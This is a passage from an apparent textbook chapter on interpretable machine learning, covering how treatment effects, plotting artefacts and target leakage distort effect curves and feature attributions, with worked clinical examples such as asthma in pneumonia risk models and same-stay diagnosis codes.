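A code for "missing" distorts a curve at one point, but in other cases a whole effect is in the wrong direction even though every value in the column is correct. The best-known example comes from a mid-1990s research project that tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die. Hospitals could then admit the high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients, which is cheaper and, for low-risk patients, safer.

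### Asthma and pneumonia

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a project in which neural networks gave the most accurate predictions of which pneumonia patients would die. On one dataset, a network had an AUROC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. (AUROC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who died as higher risk than a random one who survived.) The researchers also tried a program that learns readable if-then rules. It was less accurate, but one rule it learned was that pneumonia patients with asthma have a lower risk of death than other patients.

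Doctors expect asthma to raise the risk of dying from pneumonia, but the rule that it lowers the risk described the records correctly. Hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. Caruana (2017), in *Transparent ML*, adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner.

The intended use made this pattern dangerous. The records show how often patients die under usual care, but a hospital deciding whom to admit needs to know how often they would die without it. Suppose 9% of asthmatics die under usual care and 25% would die at home, while the figures for other patients are 11% and 15%. A model trained on the records ranks asthmatics as the safer group, so a hospital that follows it sends home the patients who most need a bed. The test score doesn't reveal the problem, because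 the held-out patients received the same care as the training patients. Caruana (2022) considers the unedited model correct for an insurer that wants to forecast deaths under usual care.

The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the asthma pattern too. They knew several ways to remove it, such as training without asthmatics or dropping the asthma column. But they could not read the networks, so they could not tell what else needed fixing. Pregnant women might also have received intensive treatment, for example, which would have taught the networks that pregnancy lowers the risk. The team chose logistic regression instead. It had the same asthma effect, but changing one coefficient corrected it.

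Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted an additive model with a few pairwise interaction terms to 14,199 patients from the project, 10.86% of whom had died. Its AUROC was 0.857, slightly better than a random forest (0.846) or logistic regression (0.843). In this model, asthma again lowered the predicted risk, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspect the same cause, since these patients may also get earlier and more aggressive care. According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a conference abstract, the 1990s network had probably also learned that chest pain and heart disease lower the risk. Nobody noticed at the time because the rule program had produced no such rules.

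Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025), in *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, measured the size of these effects. The odds of death were more than 30% lower with a history of chest pain, 20% lower with asthma and 18% lower with chronic lung disease. An additive model on the log-odds scale multiplies such effects. For a patient with all three conditions and an otherwise average risk, the odds are at most

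$$\frac{0.1086}{1-0.1086} \times 0.70 \times 0.80 \times 0.82 \approx 0.056$$

which is a probability of about 5.3%. The model would therefore halve the predicted risk of someone whom most doctors would see as especially vulnerable.

An analyst can repair the fitted model by deleting its asthma term, which leaves the other terms unchanged. The analyst can instead drop the asthma column and retrain, but correlated features such as wheezing may then take over part of the effect. Neither repair gives the true risk for an untreated asthmatic, because the data contain few such patients and, as Caruana points out, collecting more would be unethical. An expert can redraw the term so that asthma raises the risk, but the size of the increase is then a medical judgement.

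### Jumps and reversals at treatment thresholds

Asthma is a yes/no feature, so treatment can only shift its effect up or down. With a continuous measurement, treatment changes the shape of the curve, because doctors often start or intensify treatment at a round number. Lengerich and colleagues simulated this. As a simple example, suppose an untreated patient's risk of death, in percent, is five times the level of some substance in the blood, while a treated patient's risk is 12% at every level. Doctors should start treatment at a level of 2.4, where the two risks are equal.

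If they start treatment at 3.5 instead, the observed risk climbs to 17.5% just below 3.5 and then drops to 12%. If they follow the threshold loosely, so that the share of patients treated rises steadily from none at 3 to all at 4, the observed risk peaks at about 15.2% near a level of 3.2 and then falls gradually to 12% at 4. In both cases the sickest patients appear safer than moderately sick ones, and a model trained on these records will predict lower risk for the sickest patients.

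Lengerich and colleagues found both shapes in pneumonia records from 78 US hospitals. The risk of death rose abruptly when systolic blood pressure (the pressure as the heart contracts) fell below 80. The risk fell when creatinine was above 5 mg/dL, although such a level indicates advanced kidney failure. The researchers could not tell from these records whether treatment was responsible, so they turned to MIMIC-IV, a newer version of the intensive-care database, which includes treatments.

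The healthy range for blood sodium is 135 to 145 mEq/L, and risk rises above it as expected. But risk starts to fall at 150, and patients above 155 have a lower risk than patients at 145. Lengerich and colleagues plotted the share of patients who received water and electrolytes at each sodium level and found that it increased at 150. For creatinine, risk peaked between 3 and 5, and the use of continuous dialysis rose sharply at 3 and again at 6. In both cases, treatment increases near the values where risk starts to fall. This is good evidence that treatment changes the shape of the curves, although the researchers note that only prospective studies could establish the cause.

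They also compared three versions of MIMIC, which together cover three decades at one hospital. Jumps in risk at ages 50, 55 and 60 became smoother over time, while a jump at 80 remained. The dip at high sodium appeared in all three versions, and the fall in risk at high creatinine became stronger. A model trained on old records may therefore reflect treatment practices that doctors have since given up.

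To search for such shapes automatically, Lengerich and colleagues wrote two tests for tree-based additive models. The test for jumps compares the fitted curve $f$ with a copy $\tilde f$ in which a straight line replaces the step at one threshold:

$$T = \log P(Y \mid X, f) - \log P(Y \mid X, \tilde f)$$

Here $X$ holds the features and $Y$ the outcomes. A positive $T$ means that the jump fits the outcomes better than the line does. Calculating $T$ on held-out rows is safer, because a jump that the trees fitted to the training rows will usually fit those rows better than a line would. The test for reversals reports peaks, where the slope changes from positive to negative, but not valleys, because a valley in a risk curve is usually the healthy range.

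### Different algorithms, different curves

A jump may also come from the algorithm that fitted the curve. Chang and colleagues trained several kinds of additive model on COMPAS, records of 6,172 Florida defendants, to predict who would reoffend. An EBM variant that always adds its next tree to the most informative feature showed no effect of race, while a model built from smooth splines showed a strong one. The splines also showed risk rising steeply with length of stay, whereas FLAM, an algorithm that penalises every change between neighbouring values, produced a flat line. The three models had AUROCs of 0.745, 0.743 and 0.742, and these differences were smaller than the variation between repeated runs of a single algorithm.

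To find out which curves were closest to the truth, the researchers kept the features of six real datasets and replaced the outcomes with ones generated by a known additive model. They used five kinds of generating model, from straight lines to jagged steps, and scored each algorithm by how closely its curves matched the true ones. On each dataset, the best algorithm scores 100 and the worst scores 0. The last column shows each algorithm's lowest score across the five generators, averaged over the datasets.

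| Algorithm | Mean AUROC on ten real datasets | Worst-case match to the true curves |
|---|---|---|
| EBM | 0.866 | 38.1 |
| Boosted trees with one split each | 0.866 | 52.2 |
| FLAM | 0.864 | 53.8 |
| Splines | 0.865 | 35.1 |

Accuracy is nearly identical throughout, but how closely the models match the truth varies. EBMs match it only slightly better than splines, so the main reason to use them to find data faults is their ability to follow sudden changes.

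That ability can also produce artefacts. On the real MIMIC-II data, only the tree-based models showed dips in the risk of death at systolic pressures near 175, 200 and 225. Chang and colleagues attribute the dips to treatment thresholds, which is plausible. But when they generated the outcomes from smooth curves, the tree-based models still showed a drop at 175 and a jump at 225. Treatment decisions could not have caused those, so at least two of the three dips in the real data may be partly artefacts. A plot of treatment rates against blood pressure would help show whether treatment explains the dips.

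It helps analysts to fit more than one algorithm, because a change that appears with both trees and splines is unlikely to be an artefact of either. A change that appears only with trees could be a real jump that splines cannot follow, so it needs to be checked against the records. Chang and colleagues found that splines also extrapolate too confidently where there are few rows.

### Opposite effects in individual profiles

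Boosted trees of normal depth, random forests and neural networks are not additive, so their average curves can hide opposite effects, as happened with the bank's borrowers. Goldstein and colleagues, for example, modelled the symptom scores of 156 patients in a depression trial, each of whom had received either cognitive therapy or the drug paroxetine. The partial dependence on treatment was flat, but switching an individual patient from therapy to the drug changed the predicted score by between -3 and +3 points, almost 20% of the range of scores in the data. The model generally predicted better results with therapy for married patients and with the drug for unmarried ones.

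Such differences are hard to see when the profiles start at different heights. Centring solves this by subtracting each profile's value at a common reference point $v^*$, usually the lowest value of the feature:

$$\hat f^{(i)}_{\text{cent}}(v) = \hat f^{(i)}(v) - \hat f^{(i)}(v^*)$$

All curves then start at zero and show only the change. In the earlier bank example, centring at no late payments gives borrower A the values 0, 0.10 and 0.20, while B and C both have 0, -0.05 and -0.10. The curves for B and C, the two new customers, now overlap and slope down, while A's slopes up.

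Goldstein and colleagues colour each profile by a second feature to find out what separates the groups. They did this for a neural network that predicts the quality scores of 5,000 white wines. The predicted score rose with pH on average, but for many wines with little alcohol it fell at first and rose only at higher pH, where the data contained no such wines.

In a plot of individual profiles for thousands of rows, the lines cover one another, a problem that *VINE* (2019) raises. Plotting a random sample of rows is often enough. Scikit-learn's page *Partial Dependence and Individual Conditional Expectation plots* recommends drawing the profiles and their average together.

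Profiles also diverge somewhat by chance, so Goldstein and colleagues propose a visual test. The analyst generates 19 datasets in which the feature has the same effect on every row, refits the model to each, and hides the real plot among the 19 that result. If someone can pick out the real plot, the divergence is significant at the 5% level. The depression plot was easy to pick out, but the evidence of divergence in the wine plot was modest.

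### Two hospitals, two units

Profiles can also reveal a fault in how people merged the data. Suppose a model predicts the risk of a complication after surgery from weight, hospital and other features. Hospital K records weight in kilograms and hospital P in pounds, and someone combined the two columns without converting either. Each hospital has 500 patients. The true risk is 0.10 percentage points per kilogram, so a patient who weighs 80 kg has a risk of 8%. Since a pound is 0.4536 kg, the model learns

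$$\hat f = \begin{cases} 0.10\,w & \text{at hospital K} \\ 0.0454\,w & \text{at hospital P} \end{cases}$$

where $w$ is the number in the weight column and the output is in percent. To keep the example simple, the other features have no effect.

| | w = 60 | w = 100 | w = 140 | w = 180 | w = 220 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profile, hospital K | 6.0 | 10.0 | 14.0 | 18.0 | 22.0 |
| Profile, hospital P | 2.7 | 4.5 | 6.4 | 8.2 | 10.0 |
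| Partial dependence | 4.4 | 7.3 | 10.2 | 13.1 | 16.0 |
| Centred profile, K | 0 | 4.0 | 8.0 | 12.0 | 16.0 |
| Centred profile, P | 0 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 5.4 | 7.3 |

The average curve rises steadily with weight, as a surgeon would expect, and shows no sign of an error. The individual profiles, however, form two bundles. In the centred version, the slope for hospital K is 2.2 times the slope for hospital P, which is the number of pounds in a kilogram. Colouring the lines by hospital would identify the source.

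As with the heart rates stored as zero, the model stays accurate until the hospital changes how it records weight. If hospital P switched to kilograms, the model would predict a risk of 3.6% instead of 8% for an 80 kg patient there.

The profiles split only because the hospital is one of the model's inputs. A related input, such as a postcode, could have the same effect. Without any such input, the model would fit one compromise curve to both groups and every profile would have the same shape. An EBM without a pair term for weight and hospital has the same limitation. The analyst could still find the fault in a histogram of the weight column, which would have one hump near 80 and another near 176.

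### Rows that cannot exist

Some rows in the table also describe implausible patients. At $w = 220$, the profile for hospital K describes people who weigh 220 kg, and at $w = 60$, the profile for hospital P describes adults who weigh 27 kg. The hospitals may have no such patients, so the model may be extrapolating there. Such rows arise in both partial dependence and individual profiles when features correlate, and scikit-learn calls them "absurd data points". *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) recommends both methods only for independent features.

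Blood pressure is a clear case. The systolic pressure is the peak in each heartbeat and the diastolic pressure is the lowest point, so the systolic value must be the higher one. Suppose the data contain these four patients:

| Patient | Systolic | Diastolic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 60 |
| 2 | 110 | 70 |
| 3 | 130 | 85 |
| 4 | 150 | 95 |

Suppose also that the model has learned that low systolic pressure is dangerous. For any possible patient, its predicted risk in percent is $30 - 0.1S$, where $S$ is the systolic pressure. For impossible rows, where the systolic value is below the diastolic one, the model had no data and happens to return 5%.

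To calculate partial dependence at a systolic pressure of 80, the analyst enters 80 for all four patients. Patient 4 then has a systolic pressure of 80 and a diastolic pressure of 95, which no living person can have, and patient 3 is impossible too. The average is

$$\mathrm{PD}(80) = \frac{22 + 22 + 5 + 5}{4} = 13.5$$

At a pressure of 100, every row is possible again and the average is 20%. The curve therefore makes patients with very low blood pressure look safer than those with a pressure of 100. An analyst could easily take this for a treatment effect or a missing-value code and start looking for a fault in the records. The records have no such fault, and the model would give 22% to any real patient with a pressure of 80.

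Marking each profile at the row's own value helps to show where the profiles extend beyond the data. Goldstein and colleagues simulated 1,000 rows in which two features were never both positive, and fitted a random forest. The profiles climbed steeply through the region where both features were positive, but none of the marks lay there because the simulation had produced no rows in that region.

### Accumulated local effects

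Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, proposed accumulated local effects (ALE), a curve that avoids most of this extrapolation. ALE moves each row only from one edge of a small interval around its real value to the other.

1. Divide the feature's range into intervals, usually with about the same number of rows in each.
2. For each row in an interval, predict once with the feature at the upper edge and once at the lower edge. The other features keep their real values. Subtract the lower prediction from the upper one.
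3. Average these differences within each interval.
4. Add up the averages from left to right, and shift the whole curve so that its mean over the data is zero.

As a formula,

$$\mathrm{ALE}(v) = \sum_{k=1}^{k(v)} \frac{1}{n_k} \sum_{i \in N_k} \left[\hat f\left(z_k, x_C^{(i)}\right) - \hat f\left(z_{k-1}, x_C^{(i)}\right)\right] - c$$

where $N_k$ is the set of rows in interval $k$, $n_k$ is their number, $z_{k-1}$ and $z_k$ are the edges, $k(v)$ is the interval that contains $v$, and $c$ is the constant that centres the curve.

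Intervals with edges at 80, 100, 120, 140 and 160 each contain one of the four patients. Patient 1 is in the interval from 80 to 100. With a diastolic pressure of 60, the model predicts 20 at the upper edge and 22 at the lower edge, a difference of -2. The difference is also -2 for the other three patients, and none of the rows is impossible.

| Systolic pressure | 80 | 100 | 120 | 140 | 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
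| Partial dependence | 13.5 | 20 | 18 | 16 | 14 |
| ALE | +5 | +3 | +1 | -1 | -3 |

The ALE curve falls steadily, as the model's predictions do for real patients. Simply averaging the predictions for patients whose real systolic pressure is near each point would mix the effects of systolic and diastolic pressure, because patients with a low systolic pressure also tend to have a low diastolic one. The subtraction in step 2 avoids this by removing whatever the other features contribute on their own.

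Apley tested ALE on 200 simulated rows with two closely correlated features and a known effect for each. For a decision tree with 100 leaves, ALE came close to the true effects, while partial dependence was far off at low values because it used predictions from a region without data. Apley then fitted neural networks to 50 new datasets. The ALE curves were close to the truth every time, but many of the partial dependence curves were too inaccurate to use. ALE also needs only two predictions per row, while partial dependence needs 50 if the curve is calculated at 50 points.

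When a feature's effect simply adds to the rest of the model, ALE recovers the correct curve apart from its vertical position, a result that *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) repeats. Interactions are more difficult. Apley considers the model $\hat f = x_1 x_2$, where both features are standard normal with correlation $\rho$. The partial dependence on $x_1$ is zero everywhere, while the ALE curve is $\rho(x_1^2 - 1)$. With a correlation of 0.8, the ALE curve is a U shape that rises from -0.8 in the middle to +2.4 at $x_1 = \pm 2$. Both curves are correct, but neither describes the model well, and Apley advises plotting the two features together.

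Unlike individual profiles, ALE produces a single average, so differences of opposite sign within an interval cancel. Each part of the curve also describes different rows, which can hide a fault. In the example of the two hospitals, nearly all weights below 110 are in kilograms and nearly all above 120 are in pounds, so the ALE curve would rise by 0.10 per unit at first and by 0.045 later. Few readers would question this, because it looks as if risk rises more slowly among heavier patients.

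ALE also depends more on the particular sample than partial dependence does. SLDS-LMU's *Comparison of ALE and PDP* includes an ALE plot so shaky that a straight-line effect is almost invisible. More data or fewer intervals would smooth it, but wide intervals can miss a narrow spike, just as widely spaced points can in partial dependence. It is best to draw ALE alongside the profiles and treat a disagreement between them as a reason to look at correlated features.

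### Four causes of an odd curve

An implausible curve can result from a recording error, a real effect of treatment or policy, too few rows, or an artefact of the plot. The table lists a check that can confirm or rule out each cause, starting with the easiest.

| Cause | Deciding check | Result that confirms it |
|---|---|---|
| Too few rows | Count the rows in the odd range and refit on random resamples | The curve varies so much between refits that an ordinary shape would also fit |
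| Artefact of the plot | Draw ALE and mark the real values on the profiles | The odd shape disappears, or lies where there are no real rows |
| Recording error | Compare the affected rows with the original records | The stored values differ from the originals |
| Treatment or policy | Plot the treatment rate, or the rule's application, against the same feature | It changes where the outcome changes |

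In the pneumonia model's curve for age, risk oddly jumps slightly at 67 and again at 86, then falls above 100. Caruana and colleagues refitted the model on 100 resamples of the training data and drew the variation as error bars. Very few patients were older than 95, and the bars above 90 were wide enough to be consistent with a constant risk, so the fall is probably due to too few rows. The bars were fairly narrow around 67, so that jump may be real, perhaps because people who retired at about 65 changed their insurance and sought care later. The jump at 86 is unexplained. Doctors may treat patients over 85 differently, or the jump may be an artefact of the model. Caruana and colleagues suggest refitting on another sample to see whether it persists.

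Data from another period can help expose a coding error, but not always conclusively. The jumps at ages 50, 55 and 60 in the intensive-care data also faded over time, probably because treatment had improved. The analyst needs the original records or the treatment rates to distinguish a coding error from a treatment effect that has faded. The plots of an additive model do not average over impossible rows, so the analyst should check for artefacts by fitting a different algorithm.

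Some odd effects are correct and harmless. Caruana and colleagues' second model predicts whether patients will return to hospital within 30 days. They found that the risk was lower for people with 100 to 200 outpatient visits in the past year. Many of these people were dialysis patients who received regular care at visits once or twice a week. The model was meant to predict readmission under that care, so the effect needed no repair.

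The right response depends on the cause. If the cause is a recording error, the developer corrects the data and refits the model. An artefact of the plot requires a better plot but no change to the model. Where rows are scarce, the developer can restrict the shape of the curve. Caruana, for example, removes the fall in risk above age 100 by not allowing risk to decrease with age. If treatment is the cause, the data are correct, and more data of the same kind will only make the estimate of the misleading effect more precise. The developer then has to edit the term, as with asthma, or limit the model to uses in which patients will still receive the same treatment.

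## Feature attributions and target leakage

The effect curve of a leaking feature often looks sensible, unlike the strange shapes produced by a missing-value code or a treatment effect. If a model that predicts heart attacks includes a column for angina (chest pain caused by poor blood flow to the heart), it will predict a higher risk for people with angina, as any doctor would expect. Heavy reliance on that column suggests a leak, so the analyst needs a ranking of the features by importance as well as a plot of each one.

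*AquaSense-ICS* (2026) reports a leak found through a SHAP ranking. In the first version of this dataset for monitoring water quality, a rule computed the label from columns that the classifier also received as inputs, and the classifier simply reconstructed that rule. Accuracy had hidden the problem, but the SHAP ranking gave 99.7% of the total importance to those columns and their modified copies. About 67% went to temperature, humidity and gas resistance, which describe the surroundings rather than the water.

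### From a ranking to a refitted model

Suppose a hospital wants to predict, on the day of admission, which patients will die during their stay.

1. Rank the features by attribution, for example by their mean absolute SHAP values on held-out rows.
2. Fit a simple model to each leading feature alone and record its AUROC. A single column that nearly solves a hard problem deserves suspicion.
3. Find out when someone wrote each value into the database, and whether anyone could have changed it later. The date of the event is not enough, since the value may reach the database later.
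4. Remove the columns that were not available at the time of prediction, along with any copies. Then check whether the remaining columns can reconstruct them.
5. Refit the model, including any feature selection, and measure the loss on the same test rows:

$$\Delta = \mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{all features}} - \mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{without the suspects}}$$

For a yes/no feature, the AUROC in step 2 depends on only two numbers:

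$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + t - f)$$

where $t$ is the share of positive cases that have the feature and $f$ is the share of negative cases that have it. If 50% of the patients who die and 1% of the survivors have a "do not resuscitate" order, the order alone gives an AUROC of 0.745.

The analyst can use the ranking to decide which columns to look up first, but can only determine whether a column is a leak from the history of the data. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) also assesses leakage and influence separately, for language models that "forecast" past events. It checks the claims in a model's reasoning for leaked information and weights each claim by its Shapley value, because a leaked claim does less harm if it doesn't change the forecast.

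A large loss in step 5 does not prove that there was a leak. For example, *Explainable Machine Learning for Head and Neck Cancer Risk Stratification* tested the removal of four diagnoses that might reflect the diagnostic work-up or advanced disease: cancer in the lymph nodes, a lump or swelling, difficulty swallowing, and severe wasting. Without them, the C-index, a counterpart of AUROC for the time until an event, fell from 0.916 to 0.882 in the best model and by 0.044 and 0.048 in the other two. Cancer in the lymph nodes probably means that doctors have already found the disease, but difficulty swallowing could be a useful early sign, and the loss combines the effects of removing both. The loss may also be too high, because the researchers removed the diagnoses after selecting features, so columns rejected in favor of those diagnoses could not return.

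### Strong features that are legitimate, and leaks that rank low

A feature can dominate a model because it really does drive the outcome. In *Feature-Function Curvature Analysis*, Najafi, Luo and Liu (2025) trained a neural network on artificial loan data that had no leak and in which income strongly influenced the outcome by design. Income had a SHAP importance of 22.5, or 58% of the total, and the next feature had 7.6.

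Conversely, a leak can rank low because few rows contain it. In a logistic regression, suppose a yes/no feature has coefficient $\beta$ and a share $p$ of patients have it. If replacement values come from all rows, the feature's SHAP value is $\beta(1-p)$ for patients who have it and $-\beta p$ for everyone else. The mean absolute value is therefore

$$\overline{|\phi|} = 2\,|\beta|\,p\,(1-p)$$

A leaking feature can have a low mean absolute SHAP value if few rows have it. For example, a diagnosis of brain death might multiply the odds of dying in hospital by 113, which gives it a log-odds coefficient $\beta$ of about 4.73. If one patient in 1,000 has the diagnosis, its mean absolute SHAP value is only 0.009. An ordinary feature that half the patients have and that adds 0.5 to the log-odds has a value of 0.25, about 26 times as much. Checking how well the diagnosis alone predicts death can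 also miss the leak. If 5% of the patients who die have the diagnosis and no survivor does, its AUROC is 0.525, barely better than guessing. To find such leaks, the analyst can average the attributions over only the rows that have the feature, or list the largest attributions in individual rows.

Several columns can also leak the target together even when each predicts it only weakly alone. Suppose a rule labels a water sample unsafe if any one of five readings is out of range, and the five problems are equally common and never coincide. Each reading alone then identifies a fifth of the unsafe samples and no safe ones, which gives an AUROC of 0.60, while a model with all five readings reaches 1.

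Some leaks barely affect accuracy. A tutorial for the Python library Shapash deliberately adds one to *Titanic* passenger data. The new column gives the survival rate of everyone with the same title, such as Mr or Mrs, including those in the test set. The tutorial treats the column's dominance as a warning sign and calls the resulting performance overly optimistic. But test accuracy was 0.803 with the column and 0.798 without it, a difference of one passenger in 223. The model already had each passenger's title as an input, and in a large group one person's outcome hardly changes the average.

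Averages over small groups leak much more about the target. In an example from the documentation of the R package *bioLeak* (2026), adding a column with the share of each subject's records that are positive raised the AUROC from 0.54 to 0.92, even though the split kept each subject's records together.

### Automatic rules

Some commercial platforms run a version of these checks by default. DataRobot scores each feature against the target with a normalised Gini coefficient. It flags features above 0.85 and removes those above 0.975 from the list it uses for automatic modelling. For a yes/no outcome, this coefficient is $2 \times \mathrm{AUROC} - 1$, so the thresholds correspond to AUROCs of 0.925 and 0.9875.

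According to *Data leakage and shift detection in Driverless AI*, H2O's platform ranks the features of a fitted model by importance and then builds a simple model on each significant one. By default, it notifies the user about any feature whose own model has an AUROC of at least 0.8, and drops the feature if the AUROC exceeds 0.999. A further setting of 0.95 applies to the original data. For numerical outcomes, the platform uses R² instead of AUROC.

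Both rules are good at finding near-copies of the target, such as a "reason for leaving" column in a model that predicts which customers will leave. Their removal thresholds are high enough to spare most legitimate features. But neither rule would flag the brain-death code or the five water readings, because both evaluate each column separately and over all rows.

Choosing a threshold is hard even when the ranking is good. Upendra, Dorais and colleagues (2026), in *Support-Set Target Leakage in Relational Foundation Models during In-Context Learning*, studied models that receive labelled example rows, with linked tables, and predict new rows without retraining. They planted target-derived columns in the examples and left the new rows clean. They ranked the columns with Integrated Gradients, which adds up the output's sensitivity to an input as that input moves from a neutral baseline to its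 real value. With three leaks in the main table, the chance that a leak ranked above a sound column was over 90% on each of the five tasks.

Removing the flagged columns worked much less well. On two tasks from a database of events, the detector flagged every leak, but also about five sound columns for each leak. The models' F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, was 0.674 on clean data and 0.500 with the leaks. Removing the flagged columns raised it only to 0.589. On a task with clinical-trial data, the detector caught two of the three leaks with no false alarms. It missed an exact numerical copy of the target, which ranked sixth, and removing the flagged columns left the score where it had been with all three leaks. When the researchers moved the leaks to a linked table in the event data, they did no harm, but removing the flagged columns cut the score from 0.688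 to 0.561.

The attributions in this experiment came from a simpler classifier instead of the final model, which may explain some of the errors. Leaks that carry the same information can also split the attribution between them and so fall below a threshold. In a companion study of 13 tasks, Upendra, Meyer and colleagues (2026) compared this method with measuring each column's association with the label and with leaving out each column in turn. The rankings were again best for the most harmful leaks, and removing columns still did not reliably restore the clean result. It is therefore safer to check a flagged column's history than to delete the column automatically.

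### Patient numbers that predicted cancer

The idea that a feature must be "legitimate" grew partly out of data-mining contests. Contestants in the 2008 KDD Cup had to detect breast cancer from mammograms. The training data covered 1,712 patients, 118 of whom had cancer, and described each suspicious spot with 117 unexplained features. Rosset, Perlich and colleagues (2009) describe in *Medical Data Mining* how their winning team plotted the patient ID numbers and found that these predicted the disease.

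| Patient number | Patients | Share with cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Below 20,000 | 254 | 36% |
| 100,000 to 500,000 | 414 | 1% |
| Above 4,000,000 | 1,044 | 1.7% |

All 18 cancer patients in the last group had numbers below 4,870,000, a range that included only three healthy patients. The pattern also held in the test data. The organisers later explained that they had combined examples from different periods to obtain more cancer cases.

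Deleting the patient numbers would not have ended the leak. In *Breast Cancer Identification*, their report on the contest, Perlich, Melville and colleagues (2008) tried to predict a patient's number range from the 117 image features. They used only harmless spots so that signs of cancer could not help the prediction. The AUROC was 0.865 for the lowest range and 0.75 for numbers above 4,870,000. Any reasonable model could therefore infer which group a patient came from, and with it the likelihood of cancer. An importance ranking would have listed image features with no names to arouse suspicion. The same experiment is a good way to do the check in step 4 for any column the analyst has removed.

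Whether the patient number is a leak depends on how the numbers were assigned. Rosset and colleagues argue that it is a leak if a patient's number range was a result of having cancer, as seems to have been the case. If the ranges had stood for regions with different cancer rates, a model intended for those regions could legitimately have used them, although the region itself would be a better feature.

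The team's other contest that year shows how a model can exploit a leak without anyone noticing. Contestants had to identify hospital records with pneumonia after the organisers had deleted the pneumonia codes. This left patients who had no other diagnosis with no codes at all. A logistic regression that treated the number of diagnosis codes as a quantity had an AUROC of 0.80. Treating it as a category raised this to 0.88, because the model could then assign a separate risk to records with no codes. Rosset and colleagues note that such a large gain from such a small change should have raised concern. An effect curve would have shown the same anomaly, a high predicted risk for patients with no recorded diagnosis.

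They recommend a strict separation in time. If the model makes its prediction at time $t$, before the outcome occurs, every input must have the value it had at $t$. This is often hard to achieve. In a project to predict which companies would buy IBM products after 2006, the team had only the current versions of the companies' websites. The name of an IBM product on a website seemed to predict a purchase, but the company had probably added it after buying. The team deleted the obvious words and acknowledged that subtler traces of purchases might remain.

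Kaufman, Rosset and colleagues generalized these lessons in *Leakage in data mining* (2012). They define leakage by what information is legitimately available, so their definition covers the patient numbers as well as values from the future. Checking dates alone may not be enough to identify leakage. *A framework for understanding label leakage in machine learning for health care* (2023) argues that the usual "no time machine" rule is too simple for clinical models, and that developers should also consider how often a model makes predictions and to whom they apply.

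### Diagnosis codes from the same hospital stay

Hospitals assign diagnosis codes mainly for billing and finalise them after the patient has left. In *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025) show how this affects a model by predicting deaths in hospital from the codes alone. They used 422,534 admissions from MIMIC-IV, 2.0% of which ended in death. The test admissions were later than the training admissions, and no patient appeared in both sets.

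Logistic regression, a random forest and boosted trees reached AUROCs of 0.976, 0.971 and 0.973. They outperformed published models that also used many other features from the same records. The split could not reveal the leak because the test patients' codes had also been finalised after discharge. Similarly, in *Data Leakage in Health Outcomes Prediction With Machine Learning*, Chiavegatto Filho, Batista and dos Santos (2021) criticised a model that predicted new hypertension cases for leakage, even though its developers had validated it on the following year's data.

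The feature rankings made the leakage in the hospital models obvious. In the logistic regression, the code for cardiac arrest multiplied the odds of death by 220, brain death by 113 and palliative care by 98. Palliative care ranked first in the random forest, followed by a "do not resuscitate" order. In the boosted trees, the order ranked first and acute respiratory failure second. The lists differ partly because an odds ratio describes the patients who have a code, whereas the importance measures for trees also depend on how many patients have it. Odds ratios for rare codes are very uncertain (the 95% interval for brain death runs from 13 to 948), and the logistic list also has odd entries such as acute sinusitis.

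The code for a minor eye injury ranked 17th in the boosted trees. Ramadan and colleagues suggest that doctors record such an injury only when a patient is fairly stable, so the code may indicate a low risk of death. Few reviewers would suspect this code from its name. The code for respiratory failure is also ambiguous, since some patients arrive with it and others develop it shortly before death. MIMIC-IV doesn't record when each diagnosis was made, so the researchers could not separate the two groups or measure how much accuracy would remain with only the codes known at admission.

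They also reviewed 100 published prediction models built on MIMIC data. Of the 92 that predicted an outcome of the current stay, 37 (40.2%) used diagnosis codes from the same stay, although the documentation for both MIMIC versions warns against it. The review does not show how common the mistake is with other data.

Hospital staff add the "present on admission" flag after assigning the codes, so relying on it does not prevent leakage. Ramadan and colleagues recommend choosing the prediction time first, then using only data that the hospital system had stored by then. Codes from earlier stays are usually acceptable if nobody has edited them since. Ramadan and colleagues also suggest that every paper briefly state where each group of variables comes from and when it becomes available.

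### What two survey questions added to ten models

Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of a leak across many kinds of model in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*. They used a 2022 US telephone survey of 442,067 respondents, of whom 25,108 (5.68%) said they had been diagnosed with a heart attack. Earlier studies of this survey typically report AUROCs near 0.89.

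Before fitting any model, the researchers sorted 39 features by their risk of leakage. They judged two features, a diagnosis of angina or coronary heart disease and a chest CT scan, to be direct consequences of a heart diagnosis. They then trained ten models with and without these two features, using five random splits of the data. The models included a neural network and two foundation models, TabPFN and TabICL, which their makers had trained in advance to predict from examples in any table.

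| Model | AUROC, all 39 features | AUROC, without the two | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8911 | 0.8405 | 0.0506 |
| Logistic regression with splines | 0.8912 | 0.8407 | 0.0505 |
| Random forest | 0.8907 | 0.8407 | 0.0500 |
| EBM | 0.8927 | 0.8430 | 0.0497 |
| XGBoost | 0.8930 | 0.8430 | 0.0500 |
| LightGBM | 0.8925 | 0.8428 | 0.0497 |
| CatBoost | 0.8933 | 0.8439 | 0.0494 |
| Neural network | 0.8927 | 0.8432 | 0.0495 |
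| TabPFN v2 | 0.8905 | 0.8395 | 0.0510 |
| TabICL | 0.8933 | 0.8440 | 0.0493 |

The loss is nearly the same for every model and about 11 times the gap between the best and worst models on the reduced features. More advanced algorithms relied on the leak no less than simpler ones and did not make up for its removal. The area under the precision-recall curve, which depends more on the people a model ranks as most at risk, fell by 37 to 39% in every model, including a drop from 0.421 to 0.263 for the EBM.

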